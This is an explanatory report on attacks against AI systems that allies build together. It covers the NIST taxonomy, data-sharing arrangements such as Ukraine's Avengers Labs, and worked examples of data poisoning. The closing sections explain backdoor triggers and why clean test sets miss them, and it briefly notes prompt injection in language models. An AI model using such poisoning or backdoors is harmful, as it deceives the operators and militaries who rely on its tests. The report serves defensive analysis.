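# Attacks on military and commercial AI systems when allies share data and models

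## How machine-learning systems are built and attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of the field, whose 2025 edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. The subject particularly concerns allied governments because they build many such systems together. They share sensor recordings and trained models, and their suppliers use public datasets and free software. Anyone who tampers with one of these shared parts can affect every system that contains it. In a December 2025 article in The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, Shaza Arif lists attack, surveillance, autonomous vehicles, planning, training, logistics and predictive maintenance as military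 uses of AI.

### From examples to a working model

The Carpentries Incubator's *Introduction to Deep Learning* defines machine learning as the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers improve from experience without being explicitly programmed for the task. To build a program that tells warships from merchant ships in photographs, a conventional programmer would write rules about hulls, masts and deck guns. A machine-learning developer instead collects photographs, has people label each one with the right answer, and uses an optimisation procedure to find the rule. The labelled photographs are the training data. The model is a mathematical function that takes in a photograph and returns a label. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine which label each photograph gets. They are usually random at the start, so the model's first answers are worthless.

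Training needs a measure of how wrong those answers are. A loss function ℓ compares the model's answer on one example with the label and returns a number, small when the two agree and large when they do not. For n examples with inputs x₁ to xₙ, labels y₁ to yₙ and parameters θ, the quantity to make small is the average loss:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

In words: run the model f on every example, score each answer against its label, add up the scores and divide by n. The training software then computes the gradient, ∇L(θ), which gives for every parameter how steeply the loss rises when that parameter grows a little. Since the aim is to lower the loss, each parameter moves a short way in the opposite direction:

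θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice the software estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step and takes many thousands of steps.

Suppose a model has one parameter, a weight w that multiplies its input. The loss is the squared error, and the only training example has input 2 and label 6, so the correct weight is 3. Starting from w = 1, the model outputs 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With η = 0.05, one step raises w to 1.8 and the output to 3.6, which reduces the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3.

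Many developers do not start from random weights. They take a model that someone else has trained on a large general collection and continue the same gradient steps on a smaller set of their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Lohn (2021) explained in *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that this takes less time, skill, money and data than training from scratch. Large language models are also trained in stages. The first stage, pre-training, needs no human labels, because the model predicts the next piece of a text and the text itself contains the answer. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may require 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which developers gather by scraping many sources on the internet. Developers then fine-tune the model on example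 answers and train it further using human judgements of competing answers. Often different organisations collect the data, train the model and build the application.

Before release, developers test the model on examples kept out of training, because a model can do well on its training data simply by memorising it. The result is an average over the test cases. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so it does not affect the average if no test case contains the trigger. After release, the model's parameters normally stay fixed, but some owners keep retraining their models on data from daily operation, which gives outsiders another chance to influence training.

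### How attacks differ

Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive systems, which classify or forecast, separately from generative ones, which produce text or images, but they sort attacks on both by the same criteria, including the stage at which the attack occurs. During training, an attacker may control some of the examples or labels, the model's parameters, or the code of the learning algorithm. Once the model is in use, an attacker can alter its inputs, or send it queries and study the answers.

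Attacks also differ in their aim. An attack on availability leaves legitimate users without a working service, either because the model has become too inaccurate or because the attacker's inputs make it use too much computation. An attack on integrity makes the system give answers that suit the attacker. An attack on confidentiality extracts information about the training data or the model itself. The NIST taxonomy follows the research field in calling this last group "privacy" attacks, even where the secret is a set of model weights. "Confidentiality" fits defence better, because the loss of secrets such as a navy's classified sonar recordings is hardly a matter of privacy. For generative systems the taxonomy adds a fourth aim, misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the model's output.

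Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters; the NIST definition also includes the architecture and the training data. An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs. "Gray-box" cases fall between the two, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on strong assumptions and justify them mainly as a worst-case test. But when a developer has published a model's weights, knowledge of the parameters doesn't have to be assumed, because anyone can download them.

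The main types of attack are poisoning, evasion, privacy attacks and supply-chain attacks. In poisoning, the attacker interferes with training so that the finished model misbehaves, by altering either the training data (data poisoning) or the model's parameters or the updates sent to them (model poisoning). Evasion happens when the model is in use, and changes an input, often imperceptibly, so that a sound model gives a wrong answer. Privacy attacks also target the finished model. They include model inversion, which reconstructs features of the training data; membership inference, which determines whether a particular record was in that data; and model extraction, which copies the model's behaviour by querying it. A supply-chain attack comes through a third-party component, such as a dataset, a pre-trained model or a software library.

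| Attack on a predictive system | Stage | Aim | What the attacker must control | NIST number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Some training examples, sometimes their labels | .012, .013, .024 |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then use | Integrity | Training examples and later inputs | .021, .023 |
| Model poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Parameters or updates | .011, .026 |
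| Evasion | Use | Integrity | Inputs | .022, .025 |
| Model inversion | Use | Confidentiality | Queries, or a copy of the model | .032 |
| Membership inference | Use | Confidentiality | Queries, or a copy of the model | .033 |
| Model extraction | Use | Confidentiality | Queries | .031 |
| Supply-chain model poisoning | Before delivery | Depends on the change | A supplier's model or code | .051 |

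The control an attack requires matters when partners decide whom to trust with what. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training and test data, because someone has to plant the trigger and someone has to show it to the model later. An attacker who can rewrite the training code has another way to plant the trigger. The taxonomy also covers a common restriction called the "label limit", where the attacker can submit examples but someone else labels them. This applies to malware detection when anyone may upload a file to a threat-intelligence service and antivirus signatures supply the label.

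NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), supply-chain guidance co-signed by agencies from Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, maps its risks to NIST's numbered list. The match is loose in places. The guidance puts model extraction under the exposure of training data, whereas NIST classes it as theft of information about the model. Biased or low-quality data has no number because the harm is unintended, although the resulting model may fail in much the same way as a poisoned one. In June 2025 NIST added a notice to the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report about an error on the first page of its index, but the numbers in the table match the headings in the body of that report.

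### Why protecting the network is not enough

Firewalls and access controls keep intruders out, and code review checks that a program's instructions are sound. But most of a machine-learning system's behaviour is not specified in its instructions. Lohn describes how Google's engineers realised in 2016 that a neural network would let them cut the code of Google Translate from 500,000 lines to 500 and make the translations more accurate. Those 500 lines rely on large software libraries and on data and computation elsewhere, so a reviewer could read them all and still have little idea how the system would translate a given sentence.

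If someone changes only the label of the single example in the one-weight model above, from 6 to −6, the gradient at w = 1 becomes +32. The same update rule then takes w to −0.6, and further steps bring it towards −3. The code still works as its programmers intended, and a malware scan of the training computer would find nothing, because the only fault is a false example. In Lohn's military example, a data collector renames a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet". A model that trains on enough such pictures will tend to repeat the mistake.

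The attacker also does not have to enter the developer's network. If the false example was already in a public dataset, the developer downloaded it through a proper connection and stored it on a secure server. NCSC New Zealand points out that a checksum shows only that a file matches its source, so it cannot reveal changes made before publication. A memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) treats data as the foundation of an AI system, on which both learning and the later retrieval of documents depend.

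Attacks are also hard to tell apart from normal use once a system is deployed. An image that fools a classifier comes in through the authorised camera, and a query that helps to copy a model looks like any other query. Language models have an additional weakness because they receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text in a document can take effect as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to an old flaw in databases.

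Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that some theoretical results limit what common defences can achieve. Most defences are therefore empirical. Developers adopt them because they seem to work, and a better attack may defeat them.

Conventional security remains a primary concern because AI is software and inherits the weaknesses of software. Vassilev and colleagues recommend several measures against targeted poisoning, starting with access controls on the training data. They also consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Good network security removes many of the opportunities to gain that control, but it cannot ensure that data or models were sound when they arrived.

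### What military and commercial systems have in common

Military and commercial AI systems use mostly the same outside components. Lohn divides these into datasets, pre-trained models and libraries. When he wrote, the image collection ImageNet held over 14 million hand-labelled pictures in more than 20,000 categories, and developers tended to start from it and add only what their application needed. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, had about four million downloads from a single distribution site in March 2021. These figures are old, but they give an idea of how many products one contaminated resource could reach. Later inventories are longer. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) lists seven data components, including testing data, model weights and the interfaces through which programs call a model. A commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute,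 also includes chips and cloud infrastructure.

In an example from Just Security's 2026 essay *Hiding in Plain Sight*, images from a surveillance drone's camera may first pass through OpenCV, a free image-processing library, and then through machine-learning frameworks that rely on hundreds of other packages from contributors around the world. Large companies use OpenCV in their production systems, and it is also present in robots, vehicles and drones. Military and commercial developers sometimes copy such a project from its public repository and adapt it, along with everything it depends on. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, describes how attackers can sabotage a library with innocuous-looking code that makes the resulting models easier to fool.

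Pre-trained models also pass from commercial developers to militaries. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* discusses open models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, whose developers publish the parameters, in relation to the supply chain for future Pentagon programmes. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) says that China and its partners are also adapting open models for military and intelligence purposes. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the lack of separation between commercial and military models gives attackers new ways to reach data, parameters and the defence infrastructure behind them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) focuses on the personal data in commercial models, which military reuse can link to surveillance and target lists. Both papers make policy arguments and do not measure how often such things happen, but they are right that a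 military model fine-tuned from a commercial one starts with whatever the commercial model already contains.

There are still strong reasons to accept this exposure. *ROK Defense M&S in the Age of Hyperscale AI* (2024), on modelling and simulation in the South Korean armed forces, recommends combining confidential military data with open-source tools and datasets, and simplifying the procedures for approving their use. Military data is often scarce, and a public model partly makes up for the shortage. But a small dataset also gives an attacker an advantage. In the average loss above, each example has a weight of 1/n, so one false record among a thousand counts for a thousand times as much as one among a million, although a record's weight in the loss is not the same as its influence on the finished model.

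A black-box attacker needs to see a model's answers to queries. Anyone who pays can query many commercial models, but an outsider can seldom query a classified one. However, attacks crafted on one model often succeed against another, as Vassilev and colleagues describe. If a classified model descends from a public one, an adversary can practise on the public model with full white-box access. How well those attacks transfer will depend on how much fine-tuning has changed the classified model.

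The NIST taxonomy counts military sensors such as infrared, lidar (ranging by laser) and synthetic-aperture radar, which builds pictures from radar echoes, as sources of image data, and its attack classes apply to all of them. But an attacker may need a different physical method for each sensor, since a pattern of paint that misleads a camera may not register on radar at all. Arif, in The Forge, therefore recommends using independent types of sensor, so that an attack on one channel does not disable the whole system. This is sensible but does not guarantee protection. Vassilev and colleagues cite some studies in which models that combine several kinds of data resisted attack better, and others in which attackers misled all the channels at once.

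Spammers and fraudsters practise deception daily, and the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures of computer worms. A military opponent also has some control over what the sensors record. In one of Arif's scenarios, which are projections and not reported incidents, a poisoned sonar model can no longer tell friendly ships from hostile ones. In civilian industry, plant operators often retrain attack detectors on data from normal running because the signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates a faulty sensor while that data is being collected can teach the detector to ignore a later attack. A navy that retrains its sonar classifier on recordings from patrol has the same problem, since the other side can alter how its ships sound while the patrol is listening.

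## What allies share, and what each form of sharing exposes

Suppose three allied navies each contribute 100,000 labelled images to train a model that recognises ships in photographs. The combined 300,000 images cover more seas and more kinds of camera than any one navy could cover alone. In *On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies*, a research report from the Estonian company Cybernetica, Bogdanov (2023) considers this broader coverage the main benefit of joint work, because it makes the model less biased towards one partner's conditions.

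Instead of pooling their images, the navies could exchange a finished model, or partial results during training. One navy could host a model for the others to query, or they could just use the same software. An attacker's opportunities depend a good deal on which of these they choose.

### Five forms of sharing

The simplest arrangement is to share the images and their labels. The recipients can inspect every example, which helps them find errors, but they also learn whatever the images reveal, such as the camera's quality or the location of the ship carrying it. They don't need model inversion to recover the data because they already have it. Sharing also exposes the recipients, because a false example can enter their training set under a trusted partner's name.

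One navy could instead train the model itself and send the model's parameters to the others. The images stay in the country that took them, but the recipients have white-box access. They can attempt model inversion or membership inference for as long as they like, and anyone who steals a copy can work out evasion attacks against every ship that uses the model. The recipients also have to trust training they did not see, because the parameters may contain a backdoor and the file may carry malicious code.

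In federated learning, each navy trains on its own images and sends only model updates, which a coordinator combines into one model. Each update depends on the images used in training, so it can reveal something about them. A participant can also send a doctored update.

With query access, one navy hosts the model while its partners submit photographs and receive labels. The host shares neither its images nor the model's parameters, but the partners can still attempt model extraction, membership inference or evasion through their queries. The partners are exposed too, because the host sees every photograph they submit and can infer where their ships are and what interests them.

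Finally, even if the navies exchange no data or models, they may still use the same training libraries, labelling tools or vendor's platform. A tampered library, of the kind that Gao and colleagues describe, could then damage all three navies' models.

### Four attackers

An outsider can corrupt an ally's data at the source without access to anyone's computers. They can plant mislabelled photographs in a public collection that one navy uses, or change the appearance of their own ships while an allied patrol is photographing them. The ally then shares the photographs without knowing they are misleading.

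Insiders such as labellers, data engineers and contractors already have legitimate access. They can choose which records to alter and may know which checks the records must pass. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) concluded that people are more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power, partly because they are exposed to phishing and social engineering. The Atlantic Council ran the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. It relied on desk research, interviews and a workshop, so the conclusion is expert judgement, not a count of incidents. The conclusion also covers honest staff whom outsiders deceive, which is how many intrusions begin.

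When an intruder has breached an ally's systems, the ally is still loyal and does not know that anything is wrong. The intruder can alter data or models before the ally shares them, and their digital signatures would still verify because the intruder uses the ally's own keys. The intruder can also read what the other partners have sent. An ally that deliberately sabotaged its partners would have much the same technical means, so defences against a breached ally also cover part of that case.

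The remaining attacker is an ally that follows the rules but tries to learn more than its partners agreed to share. Cryptographers call such a party "honest but curious". It sends correct data and updates, then studies whatever it receives. This may leave no trace, because the ally does the analysis on its own computers.

| What the allies share | Attacks that corrupt the model or system | Who could mount them | Attacks that expose secrets | Who could mount them |
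|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw or labelled data | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Outsider at the source; insider or intruder at the contributor | Reading or stealing the records directly | Curious ally; insider or intruder at a recipient |
| A trained model | Data or model poisoning, including backdoors; malware in the file | Outsider, through the supplier's training data; insider or intruder at the supplier | Model inversion; membership inference; theft of the parameters, which also helps evasion | Curious ally; insider or intruder at a recipient |
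| Model updates | Model poisoning; data poisoning of one participant's examples | Insider or intruder at a participant; outsider at its source | Model inversion; membership inference | Curious ally, especially the coordinator; insider or intruder there |
| Query access | Evasion by trial and error; model poisoning at the host | Insider or intruder with a user's account, or at the host | Model extraction; membership inference; black-box model inversion; reading of users' queries | Curious ally, as user or host; insider or intruder at either |
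| Common software | Malware; tampering with training code, including backdoors | Outsider who contributes code; insider or intruder at the vendor | Theft of data or parameters by malicious code | The same |

From the first row to the fourth, the contributor gives away steadily less, but its partners can also inspect less. A navy that receives images can look for false labels, but one that receives only answers to its queries has to judge the model without inspecting it directly.

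Kunertova argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ. This fits stolen parameters or malware in a library reasonably well, but it fits poisoning through a public source less well. More important for an alliance is her observation that accidents in complex AI systems are hard to distinguish from foreign interference. If the shared model starts to miss frigates, the three navies may not be able to agree whether one of them was careless or an enemy interfered.

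### The chance that one feed is bad

Assume that each navy's image feed has a 5% chance of compromise during the project. The figure is an illustration, not a measured rate. If the three feeds are independent, the chance that all of them stay clean is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, and therefore:

P(at least one compromised) = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143

That is about 14%, nearly three times the risk each navy would run alone. The risk increases with every contributor, and would reach 40% with ten and 81% with NATO's 32 members.

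An attacker who compromises one navy's feed can control up to a third of the training data, though a careful attacker would alter far less. Altering 300 images would affect 0.3% of that navy's contribution and 0.1% of the pooled data.

The multiplication is valid only if the compromise of one feed makes the others no more likely to be compromised. Suppose instead that all three navies use the same labelling vendor, and that the whole 5% risk lies with that vendor. The chance that at least one feed is bad then falls from 14% to 5%, but the chance that all three are bad rises from one in 8,000 (0.05³) to one in 20. If all three are bad, the navies have no clean feed to use for comparison.

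Real cases lie in between. If the vendor accounts for 2 percentage points of each navy's 5% risk and the navy's own systems account for the rest, the chance of at least one bad feed is about 11% and the chance of three bad feeds is 2%. If the vendor's 2% risk is added to a 5% risk from each navy's own systems, the chance of at least one bad feed rises to 16%.

Allies share vendors. Brave1 Dataroom, where Ukrainian companies train models to intercept drones, runs on software from the US company Palantir, according to *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In the UK government's press release *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, promised up to £750 million of investment in defence technology that, he said, the United States and NATO use extensively. That is the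 vendor's claim, but NATO did buy Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operations command in 2025. Palantir's customers may run separate installations, so that a breach of one would not reach the next, but a tampered software update could still reach them all. None of this means that anyone has compromised Palantir.

The navies' models may not be independent even if they have no vendor in common. Two navies may have filled gaps in their collections from the same public dataset, or one may have included images it received from another. All three also photograph the same opponent, who can deceive all of them with the same change of paint.

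### Arrangements between allies

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) have shared data, models and software at the same time. They worked under a four-year agreement dating from December 2020, according to *Air Force, U.K. demonstrate machine-learning collaboration*, in The Watch. On 18 October 2021 they simulated a combat scenario on a common platform, with one team in New York state and the other at Salisbury. Brown, in Defence Online, counted 15 machine-learning algorithms, 12 British and American datasets and five automated workflows for training and retraining. In the U.S. Air Force's *US, UK research labs collaborate on autonomy, artificial intelligence*, AFRL's project lead, Lee Seversky, described the result as the first end-to-end system of its kind, covering research through to deployment.

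A year later, in November 2022, 30 specialists from both countries took this "AI toolbox" to an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *US, UK partnership demonstrates artificial intelligence technology*. They collected data from British and American ground vehicles and drones, and retrained models on portable high-performance computers close to the troops. Users chose among the algorithms using model cards, which briefly describe each one's strengths and weaknesses. In December, on Salisbury Plain, the team retrained models at a ground station and updated them on a swarm of British drones in flight.

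The speed could help an attacker, because data from one ally's vehicle could affect the other's aircraft within a single exercise, leaving little time to examine the data or the new parameters. The toolbox included a test and evaluation process, but the laboratory's account contains no results from it, and a model card can list only the weaknesses its author knows about.

Allies can also share testing. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, listed bilateral test and evaluation agreements between the United States and 11 countries, and a multilateral programme with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The bilateral agreements let a country use another's test facilities for a fee. She argued that allies have better grounds to trust a system that performs predictably in an unfamiliar environment. The exposure depends on who runs the test. The host may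 see only outputs if the owner brings and operates the model, but has white-box access if it receives the model file. The agreements also allow the Pentagon to assign its own staff to foreign facilities, which builds working relationships but increases the number of insiders.

A month after Stanley-Lockman's brief appeared, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a security partnership whose technology programme includes AI and autonomy. In April 2023 the three countries held a joint trial in Wiltshire. According to the British government, they exchanged models and retrained them in flight. They were therefore sharing the trained models themselves, with little time between receiving a model and using it.

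NATO's plans are broader. Kunertova describes a digital transformation strategy under which the alliance would combine data from many kinds of sensors into a common picture in real time, supported by a secured data-sharing ecosystem. A false record in such a system could reach commanders as well as training sets. The attacks she lists include espionage against model weights, poisoning datasets, deceiving sensors and disabling data relays.

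### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has gone furthest in opening data from a current war to its partners. In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes Avengers Labs, a platform with five million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most of the frames come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, and the collection keeps growing. The ministry claims that a detector trained on this data finds 70% of enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month.

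The defence minister of the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced on 12 March 2026 that allies could train models on Ukrainian data without Ukraine giving away anything sensitive, as the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* recounts. Several agreements followed:

- In April Ukraine announced a partnership that gives German partners access to data from DELTA and other military systems, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*.
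- On 24 August Britain signed an agreement that will make it the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026) mentions pilot projects with three British start-ups.
- On 18 November Denmark followed. *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, covers the letter of intent between the two ministers. The Danish Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Defence signed a separate access agreement, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents* adds.

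The New York Times clarified the terms in November. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* (2026) relays that up to 12 British companies will join about 30 Ukrainian ones. The companies pay nothing, but must grant the Ukrainian army licences for any software they develop with the data. They train models inside a closed computing environment and cannot download the footage. Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the same report, adds that the companies cannot view the videos and that the encrypted platform runs on cloud servers outside Ukraine. Both outlets sometimes refer to five million videos, but the ministry's figure is for frames, or single images.

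Ukraine keeps the raw data, and its partners leave with trained models. This prevents the simplest leak, but model inversion and membership inference remain possible, because a company can install the finished model on a drone, and anyone who obtains the model's parameters can study them without limit. Because partners cannot view the data, a British company cannot check the images for false labels or suspicious patterns, and must rely on Ukraine to have done so.

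The companies also share one source of training data. If Russian forces got misleading examples into DELTA, for instance by using decoys that annotators mistook for real tanks, every model trained on those frames could repeat the mistake. This is the same problem as the shared vendor in the three-navy example. Five British companies that buy from each other gain no independent check if all five trained their models at Avengers Labs.

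The Ukrainian ministry screens the companies, and its published criteria exclude any that have owners or managers tied to Russia, do business there, are under sanctions, or operate in occupied territory. This is a reasonable filter against planted insiders, but an honest company that hackers have breached would pass it. Ukraine receives licences for the resulting software, so an intruder's tampering at such a company could also reach the Ukrainian army.

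The British uses go beyond drones. One pilot project combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at military bases. The UK government suggests airports, prisons and railways as later sites. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports, citing a defence source, that Britain was also considering using the data for decision support and target identification, where an error would have the most serious consequences.

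### Why allies withhold data

Bogdanov gives several reasons why partners are reluctant to share data. They fear that others will use their data against them, and they want to keep control of confidential records and intellectual property. Military partners also lack agreed standards for classifying the data they exchange. There are legal obstacles too. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. That ruling matters more for hospital records than for photographs of frigates, which partners are more likely to withhold to keep sensors and patrol routes secret.

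Bogdanov proposes using secure multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption, trusted execution environments and federated learning. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on data that remains encrypted, and trusted execution environments are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. He suggests two pilot projects, a network through which allies would exchange machine-readable warnings of cyberattacks, eventually across NATO, and a joint European-American study of health statistics that would start with low-risk aggregate data. Cybernetica develops such technology, partly with American military funding, so it has an interest in seeing it adopted. Bogdanov also acknowledges that the lack of a suitable platform was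 an obstacle in 2023, when none of the large US cloud providers offered a scalable one for secure computing across different clouds.

Vanessa Geidel, an analyst at RAND Australia, makes a narrower proposal in RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia* (2026). She wants Australia to pursue federated learning with Indo-Pacific partners, and she names Singapore, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as having complementary strengths. The partners would work on countering cyberattacks, disinformation and financial crime, and on maritime security. Countries that restrict the export of raw data could still take part, and they would depend less on dominant technology companies.

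Geidel's main practical example is a fraud-detection model at Taiwan's Fubon Financial Holdings, which detected 80% of fraud and kept NT$360 million from criminals. This shows that the technique can be useful in finance, but it is weak evidence for an alliance of states, whose members have different laws and face a hostile intelligence service trying to get in. Geidel also claims that federated learning permits such cooperation "without compromising data sovereignty". That is too strong if sovereignty includes control over what others can learn from a participant's data, because model updates can reveal information about the data used to compute them.

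Both proposals mainly protect against an ally that is curious about its partners' data, and partners who fear disclosure have good reason to want them. Neither protects the joint model from false labels. If one navy labels images of a destroyer as a tanker, the model will learn the same error whether or not training is encrypted, and the other two navies won't have the images to check.

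## How data poisoning changes what a model learns

An attacker who poisons training data leaves the training itself to the developer. The developer searches for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss, and each example the attacker adds can change which parameters those are. If D is the set of clean examples and P the set of added ones, the developer arrives at

θ*(P) = the θ that minimises Σ ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) over all examples in D and P

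and the attacker's task is to choose

P such that A( θ*(P) ) is as large as possible

Here A measures how well the finished model serves the attacker. It could be the model's error rate on all ships, or its confidence that a particular destroyer is a tanker. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because the attacker's optimisation contains the developer's.

An attacker would have to train a model on each of two sets of false examples to compare them exactly. This takes far too much computation with a large network, so published attacks approximate the comparison. Vassilev and colleagues warn that optimisation-based attacks may still need white-box access to the model and its training data. An attacker without that access can work out the examples on a substitute model and hope that they have the same effect on the real one. Many attacks skip the optimisation and use a simple method,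 such as attaching a wrong label.

### A worked example with two ship types

Consider a classifier that tells two types of ship apart by length alone. Its training set contains 100 ships of a short type, with a mean length of 100 m, and a group of a long type with a mean of 200 m. Training consists of computing the two means, and the boundary lies halfway between them, at 150 m. An attacker now adds ten false records, each giving a length of 300 m and the label of the short type. The mean of the short type becomes

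(100 × 100 + 10 × 300) / 110 ≈ 118 m

and the boundary moves to (118 + 200) / 2 ≈ 159 m. A ship of 155 m, which the clean classifier assigned to the long type, now counts as the short type. Ships below 150 m or above 159 m get the same answer as before, so a test set with few ships in between would hardly show the change.

An attacker who wants to reclassify only the 155 m ship needs six false 300 m records, but these stand out in a class that averages 100 m. False 200 m records would be less conspicuous, but the attacker would need twelve. More clean data also weakens the attack. With 1,000 genuine short ships instead of 100, ten false 300 m records move the boundary by only one metre, and the attacker needs 53 to reclassify the 155 m ship.

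An attacker could also remove records. Deleting the records of the shortest ships from the short class raises the class's mean length, and every record that remains is true. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, point out that researchers have hardly studied deletion. It could matter among allies, because a partner often has legitimate reasons to withhold recordings, and the others would find it hard to tell whether that partner was being cautious or sabotaging the model.

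### Spoiling the whole model or a single answer

Availability poisoning aims to make the model useless for everyone. In the ship classifier, this would take 100 false records of 300 m, as many as the genuine ones, which would give both classes a mean of 200 m. Wrong labels are also inefficient against real models. Vassilev and colleagues say an attacker may need to control a large percentage of the data. Carefully designed examples do more damage. In an early attack on spam filters, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate emails. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and started to block genuine mail.

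The INSS memorandum *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes a case in which small changes to biomedical data misdirected a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. Hershkovitz lists it among real-world cases, but it was a research study, not an attack on patients. Developers usually notice availability poisoning because it lowers the model's ordinary test scores.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers for only a few chosen inputs, so its scores barely move. An attacker who controls the labels can add pictures of a particular destroyer labeled "tanker". Researchers have mostly studied a harder version, clean-label poisoning, in which a person who checked each altered example would agree with its label.

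A neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and classifies pictures by drawing boundaries between these lists. Shafahi and colleagues introduced a method called feature collision that exploits this. The attacker might slightly change the pixels of a tanker photograph so that it still looks like a tanker, but its representation lies close to that of a particular destroyer photograph. A labeller correctly calls it a tanker. When the model learns to place this representation on the tanker side of the boundary, it also classifies the destroyer photograph as a tanker.

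*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) compared such attacks while varying the number of poisoned images and the size of the dataset. With 5 to 100 poisoned images, feature collision succeeded in 46% to 72% of trials. Convex polytope, a related method that surrounds the target's representation with several poisoned ones, succeeded in 82% to 100%. However, the attacks were highly specific to the photograph the attacker had prepared for, and in the benchmark, even slightly different surroundings count as a separate, harder case. An attacker who wants a navy's model to overlook a destroyer can seldom know in advance the light, angle and sea state in the image the model will classify.

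### Backdoors and why clean tests miss them

A backdoor removes this difficulty, because the attacker chooses what the model will react to and can later put it on any object. In 2017 Gu and colleagues published BadNets, which Vassilev and colleagues regard as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu's team added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. In one demonstration the patch was a digital sticker on a stop sign.

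*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a very simple version of the same procedure. The experimenters picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random from outside the target class, stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom-right corner of each, and relabelled them as class 0. They then trained the model normally and tested it in two ways. They measured clean accuracy on untouched images, then added the square to images from the other classes to measure the attack success rate, which is the percentage of these images that the model labels as class 0.

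A small extension of the ship classifier shows why the first test finds nothing wrong. Suppose the classifier also receives an input t, which is 1 if the ship carries a certain painted mark and 0 otherwise, and that it computes

score = length − 150 + v · t

The classifier assigns a ship to the long type if its score is positive. The attacker adds training examples of marked long ships labeled as the short type, and training fits them by making v strongly negative. With v = −200, a marked ship of 250 m scores −100, so the classifier assigns it to the short type. An unmarked ship has t = 0, so v doesn't affect its score and the boundary stays at 150 m.

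Clean examples cannot correct v either. The gradient of the loss with respect to v contains the factor t, so it is zero for every unmarked ship. In a real network, the same parameters are used for many purposes, so a backdoor can slightly reduce accuracy on clean data, and later training on clean data can weaken the backdoor. But large networks usually have enough parameters to fit both the clean and the poisoned examples.

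Even a test set with a few triggered images may not help. If a fraction p of the test inputs contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · accuracy on triggered inputs

If a poisoned model classifies 95% of clean images correctly but gets every image containing the trigger wrong, a test set with one triggered image in a thousand lowers its measured accuracy only to 94.9%. In a test of 10,000 images, chance alone could produce a difference that small.

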